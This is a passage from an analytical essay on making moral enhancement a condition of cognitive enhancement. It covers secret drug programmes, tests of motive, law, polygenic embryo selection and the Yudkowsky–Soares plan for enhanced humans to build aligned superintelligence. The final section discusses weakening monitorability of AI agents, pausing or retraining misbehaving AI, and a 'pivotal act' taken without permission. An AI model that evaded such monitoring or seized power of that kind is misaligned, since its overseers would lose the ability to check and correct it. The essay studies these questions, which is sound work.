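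Austin-Eames's most useful question is how much safety secrecy would add. He compares secret moral enhancement to a hypothetical scheme to disguise Covid-19 vaccines as flu vaccines. Only about 3% of people in the UK refused the Covid-19 vaccine in the summer of 2021, so the deception would have gained little, and it would have destroyed a great deal of trust if anyone had found out. For moral enhancement, the answer depends on how dangerous the refusers are, which nobody knows. In the earlier model, a treatment that makes people 90% less dangerous leaves a yearly risk of 9.5% if everyone takes it. If 3% refuse, the risk is 12% when the refusers are typical and 42% when they carry half of the original danger.

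He also thinks someone would probably discover the programme, because so many people and organisations would have to cooperate. The public might then suspect every vaccine, and riots or terrorism could follow. Crutchfield accepts that discovery could destabilise society, but answers that Ultimate Harm would too.

Secrecy also undermines Crutchfield's assumption that the treatment is safe. Scientists could not run large trials without many people learning that the drug exists. Once the programme had begun, a doctor whose patient complained of blunted emotions would have no reason to suspect the drug, because it would not appear in any record. Delivering the drug in drinking water would add to the risk, since people drink different amounts and so would receive different doses.

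Crutchfield argues only that compulsion leads to secrecy, not that anyone should start such a programme. He says that readers who find secrecy unacceptable may conclude that moral bioenhancement should be voluntary or not happen at all. That is the more reasonable conclusion, since a secret programme gives its administrators the unchecked power that Sparrow fears.

### Testing motives and evading treatment

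Any scheme that requires better motives needs a way to check them. A blood test can show that a person has taken a drug, as it did in Langley's escitalopram study, but not that the drug has made her less likely to commit mass murder. Questionnaire answers are easy to fake, especially for someone who has just become more intelligent, and a dangerous person may behave well for years.

Even an excellent test would work poorly because dangerous people are so rare. Suppose that ten million people want the intelligence pill, and that ten of them, or one in a million, hope to cause a catastrophe. A test that is right 99% of the time about both groups would wrongly reject about 100,000 harmless people. Only about one in 10,000 of those rejected would be dangerous, and there would still be almost a 10% chance that the test missed at least one of the ten. No existing test of motives is nearly that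 accurate. Researchers would also find it hard to develop one, because they could study so few people who have tried to destroy civilisation.

Drugs pose a further problem because their effects usually fade when people stop taking them. The Uehiro Centre's *moral enhancement wont work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014) mentions the difficulty of forcing the morally corrupt to become "pill addicts for the greater good". A manufacturer could combine the moral and cognitive enhancers in one pill, so that anyone who gave up the first would also lose the extra intelligence. A long-acting injection would also help. But neither would work if the cognitive enhancement were permanent. Even if it were temporary, a person who had learned how to make a pathogen would keep that knowledge after the drug wore off.

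People could also avoid the condition by buying the intelligence pill illegally. Laboratories could make it without the moral enhancer, and buyers could travel to a country that didn't require one. Illegal markets already supply millions of people with drugs that offer much less than a permanent advantage over their colleagues. The condition would give the most dangerous buyers a reason to use such a market, where no doctor or regulator would know who they were.

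This objection is weaker when only a few hospitals can provide the treatment. A brain implant that needs months of surgery and adjustment is much harder to sell on the street than a pill, and its makers could keep a record of every patient.

Another difficulty is that the people who design moral enhancement will not have had it themselves. If people's ordinary motives are too poor for them to be trusted with powerful technology, the designers may not be fit to choose everyone else's motives either. They might favour obedience or their own political views without noticing. Enhancing them first doesn't solve the problem, because somebody unenhanced would still have to choose what to give them. Crutchfield suggests that the administrators of a secret programme could take the treatment too, which might strengthen their motivation to keep the secret, but this is unlikely to reassure someone who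 thinks the programme is a mistake.

This difficulty doesn't make moral enhancement hopeless. Slave-owning societies produced people who argued against slavery, and imperfect parents sometimes raise children who are morally better than they are. Such progress usually depends on other people being able to point out mistakes. Designers with ordinary motives are therefore less dangerous if outsiders can examine their work and patients can stop the treatment. But a terrorist could then stop the treatment too, so any scheme has to give up some protection against malicious people to gain protection against its own designers.

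### What the public thinks

The few surveys suggest that a compulsory programme would meet resistance. Budić and colleagues describe an American study in which Specker, Schermer and Reiner asked 293 people about a 13-year-old bully. Participants read that the school would increase the child's empathy with either a pill or a video game. They were significantly less willing to support a mandatory programme if it used the pill. They were also less supportive of increasing empathy to prevent future bad behaviour than of doing so after a child had bullied someone. Persson and Savulescu's proposal is both preventive and biomedical, the two features that reduced support.

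Budić and colleagues' own survey of 337 people in Serbia produced a similar result. Participants strongly preferred methods that did not involve drugs. On a scale from 1 to 7, median support for moral bioenhancement was 3.93 among people without a degree, 3.66 among those with a bachelor's degree and 3.48 among those with an advanced degree. People who had already heard of the idea liked it no more than others did. Those who agreed that the end justifies the means were somewhat more supportive.

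The researchers also looked for patterns behind the answers. How personal a scenario was, for example whether it involved the participant's own child, explained 29% of the variation. Fear of the means and of changes to a person's identity explained 16%. Views about compulsory programmes for public security explained 8%, and whether people could choose for themselves explained 6%. Freedom, which dominates the philosophical debate, apparently did little to explain why these participants disagreed.

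The results may not apply to the general public. The Serbian participants chose to fill in a long online questionnaire, 70% of them were women, and they were more educated and urban than the population as a whole. Neither survey asked whether buyers of an intelligence pill should have to accept a moral enhancer. Still, the results count against Austin-Eames's suggestion that most people might rejoice at a compulsory programme, though he rightly says researchers should ask people.

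### The law

Human rights law makes the compulsory schemes very hard to defend. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects physical and mental integrity and requires free and informed consent in medicine. The European Convention on Human Rights treats compulsory medical treatment as an interference with private life, which a state can justify only if it is necessary and proportionate. International law also protects freedom of thought absolutely, so governments cannot override it even in an emergency. Courts have seldom had to decide whether this protection covers a drug that changes motives.

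States can penalize people for refusing a medical intervention. In *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a duty to vaccinate children. The authorities had fined one parent and kept unvaccinated children out of nursery school, but had not vaccinated anyone by force. A government might cite this case to defend requiring people to alter their motivations before receiving cognitive enhancement, since that also withholds a benefit from those who refuse. But the judges relied on a broad medical consensus that the vaccines were safe and effective, and no moral enhancer has comparable support.

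The closest existing practice is hormonal treatment of sex offenders, which Persson and Savulescu cite. In 1996 California passed a law that makes the treatment a condition of parole for some people who have repeatedly abused young children. Alabama passed a similar law in 2019, and South Korea, Poland and Indonesia have also allowed courts to order treatment. In England, prisoners take part voluntarily, though in 2025 the government announced it would extend the treatment to more prisons and consider making it mandatory.

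Parole of this kind works much like an entry requirement, since the offender accepts a change in his desires in return for something he badly wants. It also has the same weaknesses. A prisoner who would otherwise stay in his cell may not consent freely, and his sex drive usually returns when he stops taking the drug. But unlike an ordinary person who wants to buy an intelligence pill, he has already been convicted, and officials know which desire they are trying to reduce and can monitor him afterwards.

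In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent and for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought, and it advises against using neurotechnology on children except for treatment. That would rule out brain stimulation to improve children's motives, which Persson and Savulescu are willing to consider. The recommendation is not binding. It mainly concerns devices and procedures that record or alter activity in the nervous system, so it applies more clearly to a brain implant than to a pill.

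## Choosing embryos for intelligence and for character

Parents in the United States can already pay a company to estimate which of their embryos would grow into the most intelligent child. A government that feared clever people with bad motives could require these parents to select for character too. Whether this would achieve anything depends on how well anyone can predict either trait from an embryo's DNA.

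### From fertilisation to choice

Selecting embryos requires in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Doctors collect eggs from the mother, fertilise them in a laboratory and let the embryos grow for several days. An embryologist then takes a few cells from each embryo's outer layer, which would later form the placenta. These cells contain very little DNA, so technicians copy it many times and use large genetic databases to infer the rest of the sequence, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*.

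A computer then calculates polygenic scores, which predict traits by adding up the effects of many small genetic differences. An embryo's score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

where each x is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) that the embryo has of one genetic variant, and each w is the weight for that variant. Researchers estimate the weights by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. The parents look at the scores and decide which embryo the doctor should transfer to the womb. Nobody edits the DNA.

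Ishii (2026) points out in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* that the sampled cells may not match the inner cells that become the child. The parents may also not get the child they chose, because the embryo with the best score may fail to implant.

### What parents can buy

The best-known seller of intelligence predictions is Nucleus Genomics, an American company. Its embryo service cost $5,999 when it launched in June 2025 and covered intelligence along with traits such as baldness and left-handedness, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* described a similar range of traits in December 2026. Axios (2025) reported that Orchid, a competitor, screened embryos for health risks but not for height or IQ.

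In September 2026, the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry, found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for several traits, including IQ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the company will appeal.

Professional bodies oppose polygenic embryo screening even for preventing disease. In its 2025 opinion *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)*, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine calls the technology unproven and advises clinics not to offer it outside supervised research. It treats selection for intelligence as outside reproductive medicine. It also notes that the American College of Medical Genetics and two European societies consider clinical use premature.

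These opinions do not bind American clinics, and no American law specifically restricts the practice. Ishii compares ten countries, and only the United States clearly allows it. Russia might allow it for disease, and seven others, including China, Japan and Germany, probably don't allow it at all.

The United Kingdom explicitly forbids choosing embryos by polygenic score. Julia Chain, who chairs the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator of British fertility clinics, says the law permits embryo testing only for specified purposes. She says polygenic scores meet none of them because they cannot identify a particular risk. The regulator's advisory committee also thinks the scores are informative about populations rather than individuals (HFEA 2026).

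### How much intelligence selection adds

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that the benefit of embryo selection depends on how much siblings differ genetically and how accurately a score predicts those differences. If a score predicts a share R² of the variation in a trait, its predictions across the population have a standard deviation of √R², measured in standard deviations of the trait. Embryos from the same parents have about half the population's genetic variance, because they all draw on the same two people's genes. The standard deviation of their predictions is therefore about √(R²/2).

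The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score, compared with choosing one at random, is therefore

gain ≈ E[max of n] × √(R²/2)

where E[max of n] is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With ten embryos and an R² of 0.10, the gain is 1.54 × 0.22 = 0.34 standard deviations, or about 5 IQ points.

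| Embryos available | Intelligence, R² = 0.10 | Intelligence, R² = 0.19 | Character, R² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 2.6 points | 0.04 standard deviations |
| 5 | 3.9 points | 5.4 points | 0.08 |
| 10 | 5.2 points | 7.1 points | 0.11 |
| 10, with intelligence and character counting equally | 3.6 points | 5.0 points | 0.08 |

The values of 0.10 and 0.01 are illustrative. The 0.19 comes from Nucleus, which tested its latest model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. The company calculates an average gain of 7.2 points from ten embryos, almost exactly what the formula gives. Its other figure, 14.3 points, is the gap between the best and worst embryos, about twice what parents gain over a random choice.

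Academic results for siblings are less encouraging. In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, Lin, Procopio and colleagues tested scores on twins and found that the scores predicted differences between siblings considerably less well than differences between strangers. Part of a score's success with strangers comes from family circumstances. Parents with certain genes may also own more books, for example, but whichever embryo they chose would grow up with those books. In an article for King's College London, the researchers say that embryo selection is the one use for which accuracy within families is what matters.

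The gain is also smaller for many real couples. ASRM says that IVF often produces too few embryos for ranking to make much difference, and that the scores may work less well for people who are not of Western European origin, because the databases come mostly from people who are. The estimates all come from people who already exist, and nobody has followed children chosen this way to adulthood to measure their intelligence.

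### Genetic scores for character

An R² of 0.01 is not unusually low for a polygenic score. *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* cites a 2022 analysis in which scores for 813 traits explained an average of 1.6% of the variation. Character is particularly difficult to predict because a score's weights can only be as good as the measurements used to estimate them. A reasoning test takes a few minutes and has correct answers, whereas researchers usually measure altruism by asking people how altruistic they are.

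The most relevant genetic research concerns antisocial behaviour. *Uncovering the genetic architecture of broad antisocial behavior* (Tielbeek and colleagues, 2022) combined data on about 85,000 people and found only one region of the genome with a clear link to it. Karlsson Linnér and colleagues (2021) had more success with "externalising" behaviour, a broader category that includes attention problems, substance use and risk-taking. They pooled data on about 1.5 million people, and a genetic score based on these data explained roughly 10% of the variation in new samples and also predicted criminal convictions.

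Poor self-control may therefore be about as predictable as intelligence, at least among unrelated people. But, as with sertraline, predicting it does little to guard against someone who patiently plans an attack. A regulator who needed a character score would be tempted to use the most accurate one, which would mainly identify future smokers and petty offenders.

Selecting for intelligence might already reduce ordinary antisocial behaviour. Tielbeek and colleagues found a genetic correlation of about −0.4 between the two, so variants associated with higher intelligence tend to be associated with less antisocial behaviour. American children who are one standard deviation higher on a genetic score for intelligence show about 0.1 standard deviations less aggression and rule-breaking. The highest-scoring of ten embryos would be about 1.1 standard deviations above average on such a score. If the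 link is causal, selecting for intelligence alone would reduce this behaviour by about 0.1 standard deviations, as much as selecting on a character score with an R² of 0.01.

That is probably an overestimate, because it compares children from different families. Even if it is right, it provides little reassurance about intelligent people who want to do harm, for the same reasons as the crime statistics.

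### What the condition would cost parents

Suppose the law required parents to give intelligence and character equal weight. The embryo with the best combined score would usually not have the best score for either trait. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the gain in each trait would be smaller by a factor of √2, or about 30%, than if parents selected for that trait alone. Choosing among ten embryos would raise the child's IQ by 3.6 points instead of 5.2 and improve the child's character by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

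A milder rule would forbid parents from using the embryo with the worst character score. Parents with ten embryos would then choose the most intelligent of the other nine and give up only about 0.2 IQ points. But character would improve by only 0.01 standard deviations.

A small change in the average can have a larger effect on the extremes. Suppose both traits follow a bell curve and are unrelated, that causing a catastrophe requires ability found in one person in a thousand, and that only the most malicious person in a million would want to. With R² values of 0.10 for intelligence and 0.01 for character, choosing the best of ten embryos for intelligence alone would make people with both the ability and the malice about 2.6 times as common among the selected children as in the general population. Giving both scores equal weight would make them about 1.4 times as common. By this calculation,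 the condition removes almost half the danger from these children, more than the change in the average suggests.

The calculation assumes that a score based on ordinary differences in behaviour also predicts extreme malice, and there is no good evidence that it does. Selection would also have no effect on the children of parents who did not use it.

More powerful methods would make the trade-off larger. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* discusses editing stem cells, or selecting repeatedly among reproductive cells, before creating an embryo. Benson-Tilsen estimates that ten standard deviations of selection on existing scores would add about 50 IQ points. The same amount of selection on a character score with an R² of 0.01 would improve character by one standard deviation. Splitting the selection equally between the two would add about 35 IQ points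 and improve character by 0.7 standard deviations, so the condition could make a noticeable difference to character. But nobody yet knows how to get such cells to develop into a healthy baby, and scores based on ordinary people may fail for someone so far outside the normal range.

The condition would also be easy to evade, because genetic data is much easier to move than a drug. According to the Progress Educational Trust, a British clinic has reported that patients ask for the data from permitted embryo tests, send it to American companies for scoring and then request particular embryos. The HFEA responds that patients have no automatic right to this data and that clinics may not select embryos on the basis of polygenic results. But a clinic can't easily tell why a couple prefers a particular embryo. Parents under an equal-weight rule could likewise buy a separate intelligence score abroad.

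Some parents would select for character even if no rule required it. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of 1,467 Americans in which 61% were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. Respondents were open to screening for antisocial behaviour as well as low intelligence. When they had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

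### Selecting against malevolence

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann make the most direct case for considering character in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They worry about people high in psychopathy, sadism, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), because dictators with such traits have been involved in some of history's worst catastrophes. They suggest that if people ever create highly intelligent humans by genetic means, it may be particularly important to select against psychopathy and sadism.

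This is a more modest aim than making people altruistic, and few people would defend sadism. Like Bostrom's screening of laboratory staff, it makes the most sense for a small group.

Measurement is again the main obstacle. Because people can fake their answers, a genetic study based on questionnaires would partly identify variants associated with answering honestly. Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop measures of malevolence that people cannot fake. They also urge great caution about unintended effects. Ishii gives an example from selection for intelligence, citing a 2022 study that found higher IQ may increase the risk of Parkinson's disease. Variants that reduce psychopathy might similarly affect a valuable trait, such as calmness in an emergency.

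In *Should we select for genetic moral enhancement?* (2008), Halley Faust sets aside the practical difficulties and imagines a naturally occurring set of genetic variants, called MoralKinder or MK+, that predisposes people to be more moral than average. Faust asks whether parents choosing between embryos may select one with MK+, and whether they are obliged to.

If parents may select embryos for intelligence, it is hard to see why they may not also select for kindness. An obligation to do so is harder to establish. Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents should choose the child they expect to have the best life, which he calls procreative beneficence. Intelligence fits this principle fairly well, since it helps with many plans. Kindness mostly benefits other people, and an unusually kind child may lose out to others who take advantage of her. Parents who think only of their own child might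 therefore prefer the more intelligent embryo, even if they would like everyone else's children to be kind. This is the same collective action problem that Glannon describes for drugs, except that here the parents make the choice and the child bears any disadvantage of being kinder.

### Consent

An adult offered an intelligence pill that comes with a moral enhancer can weigh the two and refuse both, but a future child can't agree to either enhancement. Benson-Tilsen counts this as a problem for genetic methods, and replies that parents could also give the baby genes for exceptional health and sanity. Those genes might well benefit the child, but they don't substitute for her agreement.

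Nobody consents to their genes, even when their parents leave them to chance, so lack of consent can't settle the matter alone. A better test is whether the child could reasonably object later. She would probably be glad of a few extra IQ points, but she might have more reason to object if the state had required her parents to choose her for a trait that mostly benefits other people. Someone who shares Habermas's worries about freedom would take that objection seriously.

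The scores could also affect how parents treat their child. ASRM worries that parents might encourage or restrict the child's activities to match her scores and so limit her choices for the future. Ishii thinks that parents who trust the scores too much may neglect the education and encouragement that intelligence depends on.

A bad character score could do more damage. Suppose a couple's only viable embryo scores badly for antisocial behaviour, and they use it because they want a child. If the score explains 1% of the variation in that behaviour, they can infer almost nothing about their son from it. But they might still treat every tantrum as a symptom, and he might come to believe that something is wrong with him.

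Ishii argues that if countries ever permit polygenic selection for serious diseases, parents should tell their children how they were chosen, and the children should learn their scores only if they want to. The same rule would make sense for character, although parents could still treat their son with suspicion because of a score they had never told him.

### Whether selection changes anyone's motives

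Suppose that parents choose embryo four over embryo seven because it has better scores. The choice doesn't change the genes of the child who grows from embryo four, so it doesn't make her more intelligent or kinder. If her parents had chosen embryo seven, she would not have existed, and they would have had a different child. Such choices create puzzles that the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem.

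Strictly speaking, embryo selection is therefore neither cognitive nor moral enhancement. Douglas's definition of moral enhancement compares a person's motives with those she would have had without the change, and selecting an embryo doesn't change the motives of the person it becomes. The condition requires a change of motives, so it doesn't literally apply.

The argument about risk still applies to embryo selection, because selecting many embryos for intelligence could, just as a pill could, raise the number of people both able and willing to cause a catastrophe. Any condition on motivations would have to be a rule about which people come into existence.

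Non-identity also weakens the child's complaint. She cannot say that selection made her worse off, unless her life isn't worth living, and nobody overrode any motives she already had. She could still object to her parents' attitude, or to a government that decided what kinds of people should exist. Editing an embryo's genes is different, because without the edit the same embryo would probably have become a child with other motives. An edited child's objection would be closer to that of someone secretly given a drug.

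A government that wanted to improve the motives of children chosen for intelligence would have to do so after the embryos were chosen. A good upbringing is one form of moral enhancement, and parents have many years to provide it before a child is old enough to build anything dangerous.

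## Enhanced people as the builders of aligned superintelligence

Some advocates of human intelligence amplification want enhanced people to build superintelligence because they think nobody else could do it safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI made with current methods would kill everyone. They describe a possible alternative in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement.

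### The plan

Governments would first halt frontier AI development. Scientists would then make some researchers one or two steps more intelligent than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Those researchers would spend years or decades working out how to make an aligned superintelligence. Companies now "grow" AI systems by training them until they perform well, without understanding much of what happens inside. The enhanced researchers would instead have to design a system they understood.

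Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell whether they have solved it. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who repeatedly believed they knew how to turn lead into gold, though knowing ought to feel different from merely thinking you know. Failed experiments usually correct such mistakes, but there might be only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares hope that slightly more able people would also notice when they were rationalising, and would expect an idea to work only when it would.

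Many AI researchers would prefer that AI solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve it would be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that people could not check its answer.

In a LessWrong discussion, *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, one participant asks how a person with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. Another answers that the enhanced person wouldn't have to control the AI if she could design it to share humanity's aims. This is a good answer, but it makes the designer's motives more important, since people might be unable to correct an AI with the wrong aims. A third participant doubts that enhancement is necessary, because alignment may be about as hard as other technical fields and may mainly need more time and money. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and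 they want governments to explore other options too.

### Selecting people instead of altering them

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer enhanced people to AI for building aligned superintelligence, partly because of human motives. They describe humans as "pre-aligned", since very intelligent people have the same basic concern for others as everyone else. Enhanced researchers would still have human brains and emotions, so other people could understand them. They would need only a modest increase in intelligence, and would not have to keep their values intact while growing into minds millions of times larger.

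The Swedish data on giving and voting give this premise some support, though not for people of exceptional intelligence. But even if enhanced people had the same motives as everyone else, that would be only modestly reassuring, because the general population includes fraudsters and dictators.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the enhanced researchers might pursue their own interests, and that people could reasonably fear a power grab. They think the problem is manageable if the researchers are "visibly altruistic and charitable" to begin with, become smarter slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they add that people have some chance of telling who is really kind and who is somewhat sociopathic.

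None of these safeguards alters anyone's motives. The project would select researchers for the motives they already have and then supervise them, and slow enhancement would give colleagues time to notice if those motives changed. For an altruistic adult, this seems better than moral bioenhancement. Making her take citalopram or oxytocin as well might replace motives that people have observed for decades with untested ones.

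Selection works less well for children. Benson-Tilsen thinks genetic methods are the most likely to produce large increases in intelligence, but an embryo has no record of altruism to judge. The project could check an enhanced person's character only when she applied to join, about twenty years after her parents chose to enhance her. If it rejected her, she could still use her enhanced intelligence elsewhere.

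Even for adults, selection works much better when combined with supervision. Suppose, for illustration, that one able candidate in 20 would abuse the position, and that assessors reject 80% of these candidates but also mistakenly reject 30% of the others. About 1.5% of the people they accept would then be potential abusers. The table shows the chance that a team of 50 includes at least one.

| Team of 50 | At least one potential abuser | At least three |
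|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks motives | 92% | 46% |
| Assessors check motives | 53% | 4% |

With the check alone, there is a slightly better than even chance that the team includes someone dangerous. If the institution's rules ensure that it takes at least three people to subvert the project, the risk falls to 4%. The real figure could be higher, because a persuasive leader might win over honest colleagues, and people who want power have a good reason to apply.

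A crude test can also be good enough for choosing a small team, because turning away 30% of the decent candidates does little harm when there are only 50 places and plenty of applicants. The same test would wrongly refuse nearly three million of the ten million buyers in the earlier model.

### Whether people are harder to align than AI

Some critics reply that enhanced people would pose a harder alignment problem than AI does. In the most detailed version of this argument, enhancement happens on an industrial scale, with IQs perhaps in the 300s. If each enhanced child cost $100,000, a trillion dollars a year would pay for ten million of them, about as many as are born in China each year. Everyone else would soon depend on the enhanced people's decisions, as people might come to depend on AI.

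The critics' first concern is selfishness. They correctly note that people want power, pleasure and status, and that intelligent psychopaths can plan elaborate betrayals while appearing to behave well. But a selfish person usually has a strong reason to avoid building an AI that would kill him, and is more likely to build one that serves him. A participant in the LessWrong discussion thinks economic incentives already push developers to align AI with its creators rather than with humanity, so even technical success could lead to a global dictatorship.

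Power may also corrupt people who started out kind. A record of altruism is weak evidence against this, because almost no candidate will have held so much power before. The objection applies equally to the unenhanced executives and officials who would otherwise decide what a superintelligence is for. It is a reason to limit any one person's power, whether or not that person is enhanced.

Another difficulty is that nobody can read a person's mind. Brain scanners give only a crude picture, and people know when they are being scanned, whereas developers can read an AI's written reasoning without its noticing. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening. The critics' comparison therefore favours AI less than it used to.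 People can also judge one another in other ways, such as by watching how a colleague treats junior staff over many years.

Developers can pause an AI that misbehaves, restore an earlier version of it or retrain it, but they can't do any of this with a person. If a tenth of a generation of enhanced children turned out to be brilliant psychopaths, a decent society would have no good response, since it could hardly imprison them for what they might do later. This is a strong argument against producing such people in large numbers. The problem matters less for a small team, because an institution can dismiss a researcher or revoke her access long before it has grounds to punish her.

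The critics also regard human variety as a drawback, because developers can copy an aligned AI exactly, whereas each enhanced person might go wrong in her own way. But copying an AI also copies any flaw the developers missed. Fifty different people are less likely to share a flaw, and they may notice it in one another. People also can't copy themselves a million times overnight, so others usually have time to react to a dangerous person. That protection disappears at the end of the project, because a dangerous person would need to set a superintelligence's aims only once.

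Researchers who wanted to test how a set of genes affects an adult's motives would have to wait about twenty years for each result, and creating children to find out would be wrong in itself. Studies of existing people can't replace such experiments, because nobody has an IQ of 300. A participant in the LessWrong discussion who works on gene editing adds that personality may be harder to edit than intelligence, because the relevant genes interact in more complicated ways. These are good reasons not to rely on genes for better motives, but they are much weaker objections to Yudkowsky and Soares's plan if it uses adults who stay fairly close to the known human range.

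Finally, the critics deny that humans have any special access to good values. They think people learn most of their morality from their culture, largely through language, so an AI trained on human writing can learn it too. Current language models do have a great deal of moral knowledge, but having that knowledge is different from caring about what is right. If culture is as important as the critics say, enhanced children could also acquire good motives through upbringing and education, without anyone choosing their genes for character.

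The critics' point about history is harder to answer. Moral values have changed so much that many people from earlier centuries would think today's society had gone badly wrong. Enhanced people might change their values just as much, and everyone else might not like the result, even though enhanced people would still have human brains.

### Keeping good motives during enhancement

An enhancement could damage the motives the project chose someone for. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* (2026) considers this problem for brain–computer interfaces that would make people far more intelligent than Yudkowsky and Soares's researchers. It argues that people can protect their own values better than a company can protect an AI's, because they can partly observe their own minds, so more intelligence and better introspection should make their values more stable. The essay suggests that the interface should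 repeatedly turn its signals back into ordinary brain activity, so the user has a chance to notice what it is doing.

In one of the essay's examples, a woman with an electrode in her brain found that it aroused her sexually, and she kept pressing the button that activated it until she neglected all her obligations. The essay considers such traps less worrying than they look, because they make a person less capable. It would be worse if someone remained fully capable but cared less about people outside her own group.

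The argument about introspection depends on what the person wants. A kind woman who notices that she is becoming callous can try to stop it, but a cruel man could use the same skill to stop himself from becoming kind. The essay therefore suggests selecting people with long careers of helping others and a talent for introspection, interviewing their friends and relatives, and checking for physical signs of empathy. Enhancing several people together would reduce the danger that one of them drifts in a strange direction alone. The essay admits that this still requires trusting someone to be good.

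In the comments, a reader suggests looking for people who have kept costly promises when they expected no reward. The reader fears that kindness alone could turn into a wish to maximize happiness, which might lead someone to replace existing people with happier beings. The author doubts that a kind person would do this, but agrees that promise-keeping matters and admits having no principled way to select for it. The suggestion is useful because a record of keeping such promises is evidence against weakness of will.

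For people who already have good motives, the most important condition on enhancement may be that it preserves those motives. A project could measure each researcher's generosity and honesty before the first increase in intelligence, and allow the next increase only if neither had declined.

Good motives would still not justify everything the essay suggests. It expresses the hope that the enhanced people would carry out a "pivotal act", a decisive step that protects humanity from dangerous AI and gives it time to reflect on what it values. Anyone who could do that without permission would have the kind of power over others that Sparrow objects to, even if she used it kindly. A team that only designs an AI, and needs outside approval to build it, would leave other people more independent.

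### Access, power and the pull of AI research

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a project that controls who gets enhanced, so it can choose its researchers. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a collection of possible reasons to think amplification would increase the risk from AI, Benson-Tilsen assumes there would be no such control. He says that giving enhancement only to morally good people would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. He thinks the inventors of an effective method would have a strong, though not absolute, duty to share it, and that keeping it to themselves would cause a great deal of justified conflict. He adds that society has an interest in equal access to more powerful versions of embryo screening.

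This objection is much stronger against a permanent monopoly than against a research trial with a few dozen members. Few people think it unfair that only some volunteers receive a new drug before scientists know whether it is safe. The unfairness would grow if the trial succeeded and its members kept the method for themselves. But they would find it difficult to keep the method secret, because other laboratories would try to reproduce it once they knew it worked.

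If enhancement did spread, many enhanced people might choose to work on making AI more powerful. Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to expect this.

- AI companies offer money and status, and would actively recruit the most intelligent people.
- Clever people often like technical puzzles that they can work on alone.
- Research limited by a lack of ideas would speed up more than regulation, which mostly depends on patient explanation and negotiation.
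- Some theoretical AI research needs only an ordinary computer, so governments would struggle to detect it.
- People who seek enhancement despite its risks may be more reckless than average, and so may their children.

He also worries that the first enhanced people might form a close community, make the same mistakes and fail to correct one another, while everyone else trusted them too much. Most of these dangers do not require bad motives. An honest, generous researcher may wrongly believe that her company's AI is safe, and a moral enhancer that made her more trusting could make this mistake more likely.

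Benson-Tilsen does not endorse all these arguments, and he still supports amplification. One of his reasons, in the earlier essay, is a version of Bostrom's reversal test. Almost nobody thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so he infers that more intelligence would probably help. But he adds that one could reply that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in either direction could disrupt them.

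He also expects amplification to reduce the demand for AI. If millions of very intelligent people were curing cancer and making excellent films, people would have less reason to gamble on a superintelligence for the same benefits. More intelligent AI developers might also have a more vivid sense of what could go wrong. A person who understands how viruses spread is frightened of a needle that someone with HIV has just used, even though she can't see the virus. Developers who understood AI equally well might refuse to build it, and others would find it harder to continue if most of the world's ablest people told them to stop.

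A comment under the second essay gives some evidence against this hope. Millions of people already have an IQ above 145, but hardly any of them work on the risks from AI. Perhaps they think the risks are small, or perhaps intelligence does little to help people decide which problems matter. Either way, greater intelligence alone doesn't seem to make people take up the cause Yudkowsky and Soares want them to.

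A simple comparison shows what amplification would have to achieve during a race. Suppose that at the present rate alignment would take A years and dangerous AI would take C years. If amplification makes alignment research a times as fast and AI development c times as fast, alignment comes first only if

A/a < C/c

Suppose that, without amplification, solving alignment would take 60 years and building dangerous AI would take 20. For alignment to come first, amplification must speed up alignment research more than three times as much as it speeds up AI development. If it only doubles the speed of both, dangerous AI arrives after 10 years and alignment after 30, so humanity loses the race 10 years sooner than it would have without amplification.

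Benson-Tilsen suggests that extra brainpower may help alignment less than AI development, because alignment offers fewer informative experiments, is harder to divide among many people, and requires patience and humility as well as a high IQ. He also suggests that alignment would benefit mostly from a few extremely intelligent people, while AI development could use many moderately intelligent ones. If so, the safest use of enhancement is creating a small, highly enhanced team that works only on alignment, and the most dangerous is raising everyone's intelligence modestly.

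### Whether there is enough time

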